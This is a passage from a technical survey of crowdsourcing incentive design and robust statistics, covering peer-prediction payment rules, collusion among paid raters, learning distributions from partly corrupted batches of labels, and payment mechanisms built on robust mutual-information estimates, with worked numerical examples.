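For matters of opinion, there may be no report that everyone trusts. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proposes a protocol for communities whose members must decide whom to deal with. The protocol limits the damage from each malicious member, and this guarantee holds for every group of honest members at once, even if the groups have incompatible tastes.

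### Colluding for money

Unlike saboteurs, colluders who want money will tell the truth if that pays them best. Jurca and Faltings therefore look for payments that make lying unprofitable for a group. Simply paying customers when their ratings match fails, because customers who all give positive ratings always match.

Under one proposed scheme, the site collects at least four ratings and pays for a rating only if exactly one of the others disagrees with it. Even a good plumber sometimes disappoints a customer, so one honest rating often differs from the rest. If all four customers automatically give a positive rating, none of them earns anything, and anyone who switches to a negative rating gets a small reward. In the plumber example with a margin of one dollar, the site pays about $6.29 for a qualifying positive rating and $12.36 for a qualifying negative one. It pays an average of $1.82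 for an honest rating, compared with $1.41 under simple matching.

Colluders can get round this rule by taking different roles. If three of the four always give a positive rating and the fourth always gives a negative one, the three earn $6.29 each and the fourth earns almost nothing. Together they collect nearly $19 instead of an average of about $7. The fourth would earn more if everyone were honest, so the plan may collapse unless the others share their earnings. Jurca and Faltings conclude that no rule can prevent collusion when everyone takes part and can share the money. A rule also cannot reward honesty if workers know everyone else's reports before submitting their own, because the best-paid answer is then the same whatever a worker saw.

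Better guarantees are possible when some reporters stay honest. Jurca and Faltings generated 5,000 random examples and calculated the cheapest payments that would make honesty the best choice for each colluder, whatever the other colluders did. If colluders could not share money, these payments cost almost nothing extra as long as colluders made up less than a third of the reporters, but the cost rose exponentially beyond that. Once colluders are in the majority, no payments can make honesty the best choice in this way, because the colluders can offset whatever the honest reporters say.

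One person with many fake accounts is harder to deter than separate colluders, because that person cares only about the total payment across the accounts. In principle, payments can still deter someone who controls all the accounts but one, as long as the remaining report is honest. However, the payments needed were higher than for separate colluders, and they rose exponentially once fake accounts made up more than half of all accounts.

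### How large a group truth-telling withstands

Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, calculate exactly how many workers must collude before colluding earns them more. They assume workers can agree on a plan in advance but cannot talk after seeing the task, perhaps because they have only 30 seconds to answer. They analyse a version of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's original peer-prediction rule that compares each worker with all the others.

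In terms of photographs, their main example has 100 workers who each see a bus two times in three. A worker who sees one expects 80 per cent of the others to see it too. A worker who sees none expects 60 per cent to agree. The payments are:

| Worker's report | Other worker reports "bus" | Other worker reports "no bus" |
|---|---|---|
| "Bus" | 0.92 | −0.28 |
| "No bus" | 0.28 | 0.68 |

Truthful workers earn an average of about 0.63. If 40 workers agree to always say "bus", each earns 0.92 from every other member of the group and an average of 0.52 from every truthful worker, or about 0.68 overall. Smaller groups gain less. A group of 28 can still gain, but with 27 members or fewer, no joint plan can make some members better off without making others worse off.

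More cautious workers might join a group only if they would never expect to regret it, even after seeing that there is no bus. Truth-telling then withstands groups of up to 44. Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues suggest that requesters compare payment rules by these limits on group size. In this example, a different scoring formula raised the first limit from 27 to 28.

Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, profit-seeking workers can gain by colluding if their group is large enough. In the harder batch, they gain nothing by agreeing always to say "bus", but they could agree to say it whenever the picture is dark. If half of the pictures are dark, regardless of whether they show a bus, two colluders always match on the same photograph and match half the time on unrelated ones. Each therefore earns 0.50 points from every other colluder and nothing from truthful workers. Truthful answers earn 0.18 points,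 so colluding earns more once the group has 37 members.

Colluders also save the effort of looking for a bus. If that effort costs one cent and a point is worth ten cents, a group of 17 is enough to make collusion more profitable than honest work. Paying more per point raises the number needed, but never above 37. A group of 37 does not care whether the labels are right, but its members all give the same wrong label on half of the photographs. The other 63 workers then outvote them by less than one vote on average.

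## Learning from reports when some workers' data are corrupt

Payments cannot make adversarial workers honest, so a requester also needs ways to learn from data that includes their reports. *Robust learning* treats this as a purely statistical problem in which nobody is paid, a share α of the workers may report anything, and everyone else is honest.

In a simple version of the problem, a requester wants to estimate what share of a huge photo collection honest workers would label "bus". She gives each worker 100 photos drawn at random from the collection.

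### Why pooling the labels fails

The obvious way to estimate how often honest workers answer "bus" is to take the share of "bus" among all the labels. If honest workers answer "bus" half the time and a tenth of the crowd always does, this pooled share is 55 per cent. The requester can't correct the error, because she doesn't know whether the attackers raised or lowered the share. If the pooled share is 50 per cent, the honest share could be from 44.4 to 55.6 per cent. Hiring more workers does not narrow this range if a tenth of the new ones are attackers too.

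*Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) gives a short proof that no way of using pooled labels avoids the problem. Suppose one collection of photographs has no buses, and a tenth of the photographs in another show one. Attackers who control a tenth of the labels can make the first collection look exactly like the second by always answering "bus". Any estimate must be wrong by at least five percentage points for one of the two collections. When attackers control a fraction α of the labels, the unavoidable error is at least α/2.

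### Why it helps to know who wrote what

Attackers cannot spread false labels evenly over the data, because each controls only their own labels. If honest workers answer "bus" half the time, each one's share of "bus" answers over 100 photographs will vary around 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. A worker who always answers "bus" is ten standard deviations away and easy to spot. To stay hidden, an attacker might answer "bus" 60 times in 100, but if a tenth of the crowd does this, the average moves by only one percentage point.

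The scatter shrinks as workers label more photographs. With k labels each, the standard deviation is at most 0.5/√k, so attackers who stay within two standard deviations move the average by at most α/√k. With 10,000 labels each, such attackers could shift the estimate by at most a tenth of a percentage point if they made up a tenth of the crowd.

Corrupt workers can do some damage whatever the requester does. If each worker submits 100 labels, the number of "bus" labels per honest worker follows almost the same bell curve whether the collection's honest share is 49.3 or 50.7 per cent. Attackers making up a tenth of the crowd can hide the difference by submitting slightly too many "bus" labels in the first case and slightly too few in the second. Even a requester with unlimited data then cannot tell the two crowds apart. This gap of 1.4 percentage points is still much smaller than the 11 points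 attackers can hide when the requester pools the labels.

### The theorem of Qiao and Valiant

Qiao and Valiant (2017) were the first to analyse this problem, in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*. Their motivating example is a company that uses data from millions of phone users to learn which word to suggest next, while some users try to embarrass it. They compare this to the "Google bombing" that made George W. Bush's biography a top search result for "miserable failure" in 2006.

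In their terms, each worker supplies a *batch* of k labels, and a batch is either all trustworthy or all suspect. The number of possible labels, L, can be any finite number. They measure error by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of labels. With only two labels, "bus" and "no bus", this is the error in the estimated share of "bus" labels.

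Their theorem makes the following guarantee:

- The error is at most a constant times α/√k, with a probability as close to one as the requester likes.
- The number of workers needed is proportional to (L + k)/α², plus a term that depends on how certain she wants to be.
- The adversarial share must be below 1/900.
- The running time grows exponentially with L.

Qiao and Valiant also prove that no method can improve on the rate α/√k by more than a constant factor. If honest workers' distributions differ slightly, each lying within η of the target, the error also grows in proportion to η.

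The method works out the probability of one set of labels at a time:

1. Choose a set, such as "bus or coach", and count how many of each worker's labels fall into it.
2. Compare the spread of these counts with what honest workers would produce at each possible share. Accept a share if the two differ by no more than 2α.
3. Do this for every set of labels, then use a linear programme to find one distribution that roughly fits all the results.

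The second step rejects the pooled answer of 55 per cent in the earlier example, where a tenth of the crowd always says "bus". If honest workers said "bus" 55 per cent of the time, the observed counts would differ from the expected ones by about 42 per cent in total variation distance. At 50 per cent, the difference is only 10 per cent, which the attackers can account for.

The requester cannot simply compare whole batches when there are many labels. With 200 equally common labels and 100 photographs per worker, even a perfect worker uses at most half of the labels, so the label frequencies in every honest batch are far from the true ones. Checking sets of labels avoids this problem, but ten labels have 1,024 sets, and 200 labels have about 10⁶⁰. Qiao and Valiant's second method tallies whole batches, but it needs so much data that it suits only very small batches.

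The theorem shows what is possible in principle but is far from practical. The constant in the proof is 120, while the error from pooling is never more than α if there are enough workers. The theorem's guarantee is therefore better than pooling's only when each worker supplies more than 14,400 labels. For two labels, batches of 100 and an adversarial share of 1/900, the formula gives about 83 million workers, before multiplying by another constant. The number is so large because the guaranteed error is smaller when there are fewer attackers, and a smaller error takes more data.

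Robust learning also estimates only the distribution of honest reports, which can differ from that of the true labels. If 30 per cent of photographs show a bus and careful workers are right nine times in ten, they report "bus" for 34 per cent. Inferring the true labels from the reports is a separate step, which later payment rules combine with robust learning.

### Faster methods and larger adversarial shares

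Two groups found much faster methods in 2019. Chen, Li and Moitra (2019), in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, search for a group containing all but a share α of the workers, whose reports scatter no more than honest reports would. An exact search would take too long, so they use *sum-of-squares* optimisation, which replaces it with an easier problem whose solution is nearly as good. The requester chooses a number t, and the error is proportional to

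α^(1 − 1/t) × √(t/k).

With α = 0.01 and t = 4, this is about six times α/√k, ignoring constants. A larger t brings the error closer to the ideal rate but needs more time and data.

Jain and Orlitsky's method is simpler. It uses the fact that attackers who pull the average away from the truth also increase the scatter between workers. If a tenth of the crowd always says "bus" and the honest workers say it half the time, the average share of "bus" labels is 55 per cent. In a fully honest crowd with that average, the variance between workers' shares would be about 0.0025, but here it is about 0.025. The method must compare the actual variance with the expected variance because some sets of labels naturally vary more than others.

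The method looks for the set of labels with the largest gap between actual and expected variance. Finding the largest gap exactly is too slow, so it uses a known algorithm that finds a set with at least 56 per cent of the maximum gap. It then scores each worker by the share of their labels in that set. The score is zero if the share is fairly close to the median, and otherwise the square of its distance from the median. The method removes workers at random, in proportion to their scores, until the total score is low enough, and then looks for another set. When no suspicious set remains, it pools the remaining workers' labels.

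Jain and Orlitsky prove that each worker the method removes is an adversary with a probability of at least 95 per cent, and that the method almost certainly removes no more than a share α/6 of the honest workers. Its running time is polynomial, so it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The proof allows an adversarial share of up to 0.4, compared with 1/900 before, and the method can in principle handle any share below one half. The error is within a factor of about √log(1/α) of the best possible. Ignoring constants, that factor is 1.5 when α = 0.1 and 2.1 when α = 0.01.

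The constants in this proof are large too. With 100 labels per worker and α = 0.1, anyone within 68 percentage points of the median would have a score of zero, so the method would not remove even the workers who always say "bus". Jain and Orlitsky instead chose the settings for their simulations by trial.

The simulated results were much better than the proof suggests. With 200 labels, 1,000 reports per worker and 40 per cent attackers, the error was close to that of an ideal method given the attackers' identities. The estimate was still good with 49 per cent attackers, and the calculation took a fraction of a second on a laptop. Attackers did the most damage when their distribution was a moderate distance from the truth, because those far from it were easy to detect and those very close to it did little harm. Jain and Orlitsky therefore tried several distances and reported the worst result.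 All the data were artificial, and a more elaborate attack might do more damage.

Later work reduced the number of workers needed when the labels have a natural order, as in guesses of a person's age. If the requester knows that the distribution has a simple shape, such as a single peak, she need not learn every age separately. Chen, Li and Moitra (2020), in *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches*, combined this idea with Jain and Orlitsky's way of removing workers, so that the number of workers needed grows only with a power of the logarithm of L. Jain and Orlitsky (2020), in *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches*, removed the dependence on L, so their method also covers measurements that can take any value, but the number of workers rises with √k and with 1/α³. They also extended the method to training classifiers.

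The most recent advance is *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (Kamath, Majid and colleagues, October 2026). Its method reaches the same error as Jain and Orlitsky's and can also protect workers' privacy. Replacing any one worker's entire batch barely changes the probability of each possible estimate, so the estimate reveals little about that worker. Robustness and privacy both require limiting each person's influence, and Kamath and colleagues build their private method from a robust one.

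They also give evidence that fast methods cannot avoid the extra factor of √log(1/α). They prove that no method can remove it if the method uses the data only through a reasonable number of averages of limited precision, as many practical methods do. However, their robust method requires α to be below a small constant that they do not specify, so it does not raise the adversarial share that a requester can tolerate.

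| Method | Error, ignoring constants | Workers needed, ignoring constants | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiao and Valiant, 2017 | α/√k | (L + k)/α² | Exponential in L |
| Chen and colleagues, 2019, with t = log(1/α) | α√(log(1/α)/k) | A power of L that grows with log(1/α) | Also a power of L that grows with log(1/α) |
| Jain and Orlitsky, 2019 | α√(log(1/α)/k) | L/(α² log(1/α)) | Polynomial |
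| Kamath and colleagues, 2026 | α√(log(1/α)/k) | L/(α² log(1/α)) | Polynomial |

With two labels and α = 0.1, the formula in the last two rows gives about 90 workers, ignoring constant factors. Jain and Orlitsky's method still works with fewer, but ordinary sampling error then matters more than the attack.

### When honest workers are a minority

None of these methods can work once attackers make up half of the crowd. If 50 honest workers answer "bus" half the time, 50 attackers can answer exactly as honest workers would if 80 per cent of their photographs showed a bus, and there is then no way to tell from the data which group is honest.

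*Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016), by Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, describes two ways to learn from corrupt data. The requester can accept a short list of answers, at least one of which is nearly right, or she can collect a small amount of data that she knows to be reliable. A method for either approach can be converted into a method for the other. A few trusted labels are enough to choose from a short list. Without trusted labels, she can produce a list by repeatedly picking a few labels at random and working out an answer as if they were trusted. If a fifth of the labels are honest and she needs three, about one random triple in 125 is entirely honest, so 300 triples will probably include at least one.

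Steinhardt and colleagues apply the idea of trusted data to ratings. Suppose workers have written 10,000 photo captions and the requester wants to keep the best half. Gold questions would be of little use because captions have no single correct wording. She asks 10,000 other workers to rate randomly chosen captions, and she rates a few herself.

Let h = 1 − α be the share of reliable raters. Their errors must be independent, and when the requester thinks one caption is clearly better than another, they must tend to agree with her. They may be harsher or more generous than she is, because only the ranking matters. The other raters may collude and may know exactly how reliable raters behave.

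All reliable raters should favour roughly the same captions, so they should form one large cluster. If a fraction h of the raters are reliable, there can be at most 1/h non-overlapping clusters of that size. For example, if a fifth are reliable, there are at most five, and the requester can compare each one with her own ratings.

The difficulty is finding the clusters. If each worker rates 20 of the 10,000 captions, only about one pair of raters in 25 has any caption in common. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore work with the whole table, which has one row per rater and one column per caption, and is almost entirely empty. They fill it in as follows:

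1. Each row marks the captions that the rater would probably put in the top half. The marks should match the ratings that the rater actually gave as well as possible.
2. No row may mark more than half of the captions. Otherwise a spammer could gain influence by giving high ratings to far more captions than an honest rater would.
3. The table as a whole must be close to *low-rank*, meaning that a few basic patterns can be combined to produce all its rows. Since reliable raters share one pattern, this condition lets the method combine their scattered ratings and average out their mistakes.

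Finding the table with the lowest possible rank would take too long, so the method limits the *nuclear norm*, a related quantity that computers can handle efficiently. Attackers can influence the reliable rows only through this limit, because every other condition applies to each row separately. The limit has to be loose enough to allow for attackers who create several patterns of their own. Much of the proof shows that they can still distort the reliable rows only slightly.

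After the workers have finished, the requester rates some randomly chosen captions herself, so attackers cannot adapt to her choices. She keeps the share h of rows that agree best with her ratings, averages those rows and turns the result into a final selection.

If she wants a fraction β of the captions, and their average quality may be at most ε below that of the true best, the theorem gives these amounts of work:

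| Who rates | Number of ratings, ignoring constants |
|---|---|
| Each worker | 1/(βh³ε⁴) |
| The requester | log(1/(hβε))/(βε²) |

Neither number grows with the size of the job if there are as many raters as captions. With fewer raters, each one's share of the work rises in proportion. For h = 0.4, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, with quality on a scale from 0 to 1, the requester rates about 160 captions, which is manageable. But each worker would have to rate about 20,000, twice as many as there are in this job, so the guarantee would apply only to a much larger job.

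Steinhardt and colleagues expect that a better method would need fewer ratings per worker, perhaps log(1/h)/(min(h, β)ε²), which would be fewer than 60 here. The requester's number of ratings is already close to the minimum when h is no larger than β.

### Why a minority needs trusted ratings

Steinhardt and colleagues use a simple attack to explain why the requester must rate something herself. Suppose 20 of 100 raters are reliable and the other 80 are attackers, divided into four groups of 20. Each group secretly shuffles the list of captions. If a group's shuffle moves caption 17 to position 402, its members give caption 402 the ratings that reliable raters would give caption 17.

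Each group now has the same level of agreement, makes the same kinds of mistakes and likes the same number of captions as the reliable raters. A requester who has only the ratings can do no better than guess which of the five groups is reliable. If she rates 20 captions as good or bad herself, the reliable group's ratings should match nearly all of hers, but a shuffled copy should match only about ten. The attack fails when reliable raters are in the majority, because there are then too few attackers to make a full-sized copy.

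Claims that a method can tolerate an adversarial majority therefore depend on some further assumption or source of information. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) presents a method that can in principle tolerate all but K² of the workers, where K is the number of labels. With 100 workers answering yes-or-no questions, it could tolerate 96 attackers. The analysis assumes that attackers see the items but not the honest workers' answers. The number of attackers the method can actually tolerate depends on what other information the requester uses.

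*Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) shows that a learner can handle an adversarial majority by removing workers who give wrong answers, even if reliable workers sometimes make mistakes. The proof for an earlier method of this kind required that reliable workers never make a mistake. The 2021 paper requires only that each round remove a larger fraction of the attackers than of the reliable workers. For example, suppose there are 40 reliable workers and 60 attackers, and each round removes 10 per cent of the reliable workers and 40 per cent of the attackers. Each group has 36 workers after the first round, and reliable workers are in the majority after the second.

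The honest minority can be tiny if the requester has enough workers. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, study yes-or-no questions in which each worker answers r randomly chosen items and reliable workers err with probability p. A fixed number of trusted answers, however many items there are, is enough to recover almost all the labels if the reliable share exceeds

1/(2 − 2p)ʳ.

If each worker labels ten items and reliable workers make no mistakes, that is one reliable worker in 1,024. If reliable workers are wrong one time in ten, it is one in 357.

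The method groups workers who answered the same r items. With two items, there are four possible patterns of answers. If more than a quarter of these workers are reliable and make no mistakes, the correct pattern appears more than a quarter of the time. At least one other pattern must therefore appear less than a quarter of the time, and the requester can rule it out. Repeating this for every pair of items leaves only a few substantially different solutions, and the requester uses the trusted answers to identify the right one. Below the threshold, attackers can make all the patterns equally common, so the data contain no information about which pattern is correct.

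This requires many workers for every possible group of r items. With 1,000 photographs, it takes on the order of a million workers if each labels two photographs, and about 10³⁰ if each labels ten, so the one-in-1,024 figure is of theoretical interest only.

### If the other workers are not already honest

Schoenebeck and colleagues noted that all these methods assume that workers outside the adversarial share already do the job properly. For a learning method, the corrupt share includes everyone whose labels do not follow the honest pattern, whatever their reasons.

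For example, the crowd of 20 honest, 70 rational and 10 adversarial workers might label a collection in which a fifth of the photographs show a bus. Careful workers are right nine times in ten, so they report "bus" for about 26 per cent of photographs. If payments give the rational workers a reason to look, 90 workers report "bus" at rates close to 26 per cent, and the corrupt share is 0.1.

If a flat fee leads the 70 rational workers to click at random, their bus shares cluster around 50 per cent instead, about five standard deviations from the honest workers. The corrupt share is now 0.8 and the median worker is a random clicker, so a method designed for a few attackers would probably remove the 20 honest workers as outliers. It would then estimate that honest workers label about half of the photographs "bus".

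Rational workers who look at every other photograph and guess the rest cause a similar problem. They report "bus" for 38 per cent of the photographs, and the method will tend to settle near that figure because they are in the majority. Jain and Orlitsky's proof can cover at most 30 careless workers in addition to the ten attackers.

Trusted ratings could still help the requester find the 20 honest workers. Random clickers are less of a threat than coordinated attackers because they don't agree about particular photographs. Lazy workers who all answer "no bus" do form a cluster, which she would have to rule out with her own ratings. But Steinhardt and colleagues' theorem requires about 90 times as many ratings from each worker when the reliable share falls from 0.9 to 0.2, and only the 20 honest workers would do the extra work properly.

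## Payments built on robust learning, for any number of labels

Robust learning works only if most workers do the job properly. Paying workers for agreement gives them a reason to do so, but only if attackers don't distort the payments too much. Schoenebeck and colleagues address both problems by using robust learning to calculate the payments. The requester uses a method that tolerates attackers to estimate how closely a worker's reports are related to everyone else's, and pays the worker based on that estimate. This requires a measure of the relationship that works for any number of labels and that workers cannot raise by misreporting.

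### A measure that misreporting cannot raise

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, proposed paying each worker the *mutual information* between their reports and a peer's, which measures how much one report reveals about the other. It has several forms. Schoenebeck and colleagues use the *total-variation* form, which for two reports X and Y is

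MI(X;Y) = ½ Σ |P(x,y) − P(x)P(y)|.

Here P(x,y) is the probability that the two workers give labels x and y to the same photograph, and P(x)P(y) is what that probability would be if their reports were unrelated. The sum covers every pair of labels.

In the harder batch of photographs, half show a bus and careful workers are right four times in five. Two careful workers both report "bus" on 34 per cent of photographs and both report "no bus" on another 34 per cent. Each of the two mismatched pairs of reports occurs on 16 per cent. If the reports were unrelated, each of the four pairs would occur on 25 per cent. Each actual frequency differs from that by 0.09, so the mutual information is 0.18, which is also what a truthful worker earns under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule. In the example with buses, coaches and "neither", the mutual information is 0.50, as is a truthful worker's payment under Correlated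 Agreement. Kong and Schoenebeck show that both rules pay truthful workers the mutual information.

The measure is useful because a worker who turns signals into reports by any fixed rule, even a random one, cannot raise the mutual information with a peer. This is the *data-processing inequality*. To prove it, let Δ(x,y) be the gap P(x,y) − P(x)P(y) for the worker's signal x and the peer's signal y, and suppose the worker reports a with probability S(a|x) after seeing x. The new gap for reports a and y is the sum of S(a|x)Δ(x,y) over all x. The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, so the size of this gap is at most the sum of S(a|x)|Δ(x,y)| over all x. For each x, the probabilities S(a|x) add up to one, so adding these bounds over all a and y gives at most the original total of |Δ(x,y)|. The argument holds for any number of labels.

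Truth-telling is therefore a best choice whatever rule each peer follows. Even if every peer reversed their labels, a truthful worker in the harder batch would earn 0.18, because the formula ignores the sign of each gap. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule she would earn −0.18 and would earn more by reversing her labels too.

A worker who ignores the photographs earns nothing, and one who looks at half of them and guesses the rest earns 0.09 points. Since pay is proportional to effort, a rational worker looks at either all of the photographs or none, depending on how many other workers look. If a point is worth ten cents and looking costs one cent, looking is worthwhile only when more than 56 per cent of the others look too.

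The inequality allows ties. A worker who calls every coach a bus still earns 0.50, as under Correlated Agreement. The guarantee that Schoenebeck and colleagues seek permits this, because it requires truth to pay strictly more only than *uninformed* strategies, and this worker has looked at the photographs. Kong and Schoenebeck show that other forms of mutual information can penalise merged labels. Shannon's, the best-known, gives 1.009 bits for the truth and 1 bit for merging the two labels. The difference is less than 1 per cent, which is unlikely to be worth the effort of telling a coach from a bus.

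### The framework and its proof

A requester sees reports instead of probabilities, and attackers wrote some of them. The *robust mutual information framework* specifies how accurate her estimate must be. She chooses a way to reduce the other workers' reports on a photograph to a single label, such as one random peer's report or a best guess at the right answer. Let I be the mutual information between a worker's signal and that summary when the summary is based on true signals. The payment must meet three conditions:

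1. If the rational workers tell the truth, each earns at least I − ε₁ on average, whatever the attackers do.
2. Each rational worker earns at most I + ε₂ on average, whatever the rational workers and the attackers do.
3. I is greater than ε₁ + ε₂.

The first two conditions must hold for every possible pattern of signals, including uninformative signals, but the third only has to hold for the kind of task the requester sets.

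The main theorem is that such a payment is ε-informed truthful, with ε = ε₁ + ε₂. Each of the three parts of that definition follows in a line or two:

- **Truth-telling is an ε-equilibrium.** A worker who deviates alone earns at most I + ε₂. Telling the truth would have earned at least I − ε₁, so she gains at most ε₁ + ε₂.
- **No other behaviour pays more than ε above the truth.** The same two bounds apply when all the rational workers change their strategies, even if the attackers change theirs as well.
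- **Truth pays strictly more than any uninformed strategy.** Workers who ignore their signals behave exactly like workers who truthfully report meaningless ones. For meaningless signals I is zero, so by the second condition they earn at most ε₂. Truthful workers earn at least I − ε₁, which is more than ε₂ by the third condition.

With I = 0.18 and both errors equal to 0.02, truthful answers earn at least 0.16 points, no way of answering earns more than 0.20, and uninformed answers earn at most 0.02. The requester can scale up the payments until the 0.14-point gap between truthful and uninformed answers compensates workers for the effort of looking.

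Schoenebeck and colleagues build three payment rules, or *mechanisms*, on this theorem.

### Mechanism 1: one random peer

The simplest mechanism picks a random peer, counts how often the two workers gave each pair of labels, and puts these frequencies into the formula for mutual information. It does not remove attackers.

In the proof, attackers can shift the average payment by up to about 2α in either direction. One α accounts for the chance that the peer is an attacker, in which case the payment could be anything from zero to one. The other accounts for the rational peers whom the attackers displace. The total error is therefore about 4α plus a sampling error, and only the sampling error shrinks as workers label more photographs. In the harder batch, I is 0.18, so the proof guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 4.5 per cent.

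The incentive itself holds well beyond that point. Attackers in the harder batch reduce a truthful worker's pay most by answering at random, which leaves 0.18(1 − α). They can raise it above that level by at most 0.30α, by pooling their signals so that their reports reveal the right answer. With a tenth of the crowd adversarial, the actual gap between the worst and best attacks is thus 0.03 points, while the theorem allows for 0.4. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, the gap was 0.6α.

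Small samples cause a separate problem because the frequencies of random answers never match the "unrelated" pattern exactly, and the formula counts every deviation as information. Someone who clicks at random on 100 photographs earns about 0.04 points on average, more than a fifth of what a careful worker earns. With 1,000 photographs, the average falls to about 0.013. Someone who always answers "bus" earns exactly zero.

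### Mechanism 2: learning the pattern from all peers

The second mechanism uses robust learning to estimate how Ann's reports relate to those of a typical peer. It assumes that every pair of workers has the same joint pattern of signals.

1. The requester assigns each photograph to one of Ann's peers at random, until every peer has the same number, K. With 100 workers and 1,000 photographs, each of the 99 peers gets ten.
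2. For each of these photographs, she records Ann's label together with that peer's label. Each peer's K pairs form one batch.
3. A learning method that tolerates corrupt batches estimates how common each pair of labels is among the trustworthy ones.
4. She puts that estimate into the formula and pays Ann the result.

An attacker can corrupt only the batch in which they are the peer, so the corrupt share of the batches is about α. Using each photograph once keeps the batches independent. With the method of Qiao and Valiant, the error is proportional to α/√K and approaches zero as the number of photographs grows.

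The learner's guarantee assumes that the trustworthy batches share a common pattern. If Ann alone misreports, they still do, because each one pairs her with a truthful peer, so the proof that truthful reporting is an ε-equilibrium holds. If the rational workers all adopt different strategies, the batches no longer share a pattern and the guarantee no longer applies. Schoenebeck and colleagues therefore cannot rule out an equilibrium of this kind that pays some worker more than truthful reporting does.

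Differences in skill have a similar effect. Ann, who is right 80 per cent of the time, agrees with a peer on 65 per cent of photographs if the peer's accuracy is 75 per cent, and on 71 per cent if it is 85 per cent. Using more photographs would not remove this kind of error.

### Mechanism 3: recovering the right answer

When photographs have right answers, the requester can compare Ann's labels with estimates of those answers instead of with a fallible peer's labels. The third mechanism assumes a *Dawid–Skene model*, in which each photograph has a hidden true label and workers err independently given that label. In the symmetric version used here, all workers also have the same chance of each kind of error.

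Under this model, the other workers' signals are related to Ann's only through the true label. By the data-processing inequality, nothing computed from their reports can have more mutual information with her signals than the true label has. This gives the upper limit on pay that the framework needs. The limit holds even if the rational workers use different strategies, so Mechanism 3 does not require them to behave alike. Comparison with the true label also raises a careful worker's pay, from 0.18 points to 0.30 in the harder batch.

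After all the reports are in, the requester divides the workers at random into three groups and the photographs into two blocks. The attackers cannot know the division in advance, so they cannot crowd into one group. If Ann is in the third group, her payment takes three steps:

1. **Estimate how workers err.** From the first group's reports on the first block, the requester estimates how common each true label is and how often workers report each label when a given label is true.
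2. **Recover the labels.** For each photograph in the second block, she finds the true label that makes the second group's reports most likely, given those error rates.
3. **Pay.** Ann receives the mutual information between her own reports on the second block and the recovered labels.

The groups then swap roles so that everyone gets paid. Ann's reports never affect the labels that determine her pay. The error rates come from different photographs, so the method of recovering a label is fixed before the requester applies it to the second block.

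The first step needs triples of workers. With two labels there are three unknown numbers: how common buses are, how often workers recognise one, and how often they recognise its absence. Pairs of workers give only two frequencies, how often one worker reports "bus" and how often two both do, and triples give a third. The requester uses the robust learner to estimate the frequency of each pair and triple of reports. A standard algebraic procedure, the tensor power method, then splits these frequencies into one component for each true label. It requires that no label's pattern of reports be a weighted combination of the other labels' patterns.

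The procedure does not reveal which component is "bus" and which is "no bus". This does not affect the payments, because mutual information does not depend on the labels' names. A requester who wants to use the recovered labels must name them herself, perhaps with a gold question.

### How many attackers label recovery tolerates

The second step compares the evidence for each possible true label. Suppose there are three labels, and workers are right with probability 0.8 and choose each wrong label with probability 0.1. An honest report favours the true label over a particular wrong one by 0.7 × ln 8, or about 1.46, on average. This is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the patterns of reports that the two labels produce. The theorem divides the smallest such divergence by four times the largest value of |ln p|, where p is the probability of any report. Here that gives

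1.46 / (4 × 2.30) = 0.158,

so label recovery provably tolerates an adversarial share of up to about 0.158.

This is cautious, because if the estimated error rates are accurate, attackers who all choose the same wrong label need about 41 per cent of the crowd to win.

The formula can also give a much lower limit when some mistakes are rare. In the example with buses and coaches, workers never mistook "neither" for anything else. A single attacker who reported "bus" on a photograph showing neither would make the method rule out the correct answer, so the provable tolerance is zero. If workers confused "neither" with the other two labels one time in 100, the provable tolerance would be about 1.6 per cent.

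The learner sets a stricter limit on the share of attackers. If a share α of the workers are attackers, about 3α of all triples contain at least one. Qiao and Valiant's method tolerates corruption in at most 1/900 of the triples, so Mechanism 3 tolerates attackers as at most 1/2700 of the workers. With 2,000 workers, even one attacker exceeds this limit.

### Replacing the learner

Schoenebeck and colleagues treat the learner as a replaceable part. They prove that Mechanism 2 tolerates the same adversarial share as whatever learner it uses, and that Mechanism 3 tolerates a third of that share or the limit for label recovery, whichever is smaller. Jain and Orlitsky's faster method comes with a proof for shares of up to 0.4. Putting it into these theorems changes the limits as follows, for three equally common labels and the same error rates:

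| | Worker compared with | Limit on α, original learner | Limit on α, Jain and Orlitsky's learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism 1 | One random peer | 0.08 | 0.08 (uses no learner) |
| Mechanism 2 | A typical peer | 1/900 | 0.4 |
| Mechanism 3 | The recovered label | 1/2700 | 0.133 |

If a learner's tolerance limit were nearly one half, a third of that limit would be almost 0.167, so label recovery, at 0.158, would become the tighter constraint on Mechanism 3.

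With the original learner, Mechanism 2 has little practical use. When α is below 1/900, even the simple Mechanism 1 limits the error from attackers to less than 0.005 points. Mechanism 2 would also need, by the formula, about 15 million workers, ignoring constant factors, and at least as many photographs for an adversarial share of 1/1800 and an error of 0.01.

The newer learner makes the numbers more reasonable. With yes-or-no labels, a tenth of the crowd adversarial and the same error of 0.01, the formulas give about 170 workers who each label 40,000 photographs, again ignoring constant factors.

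The choice of learner also matters for the claim to cover any finite set of labels. With ten labels, the learner in Mechanism 2 has to estimate the frequencies of all 100 pairs of labels, and Mechanism 3 also needs those of the 1,000 triples. The original learner's running time grows exponentially with these numbers, so it could not finish in practice. Jain and Orlitsky's method could, but Mechanism 2 would then need about 4,300 workers instead of 170.

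Even so, Mechanism 3 remains impractical. With a limit of 0.133 and an adversarial share of 0.1, the requester needs about 4,100 workers, ignoring constants, to be confident that no group contains too many attackers. Each group then has more than 400 million triples of workers, each of which needs at least one photograph of its own.

### Shared photographs and shared patterns

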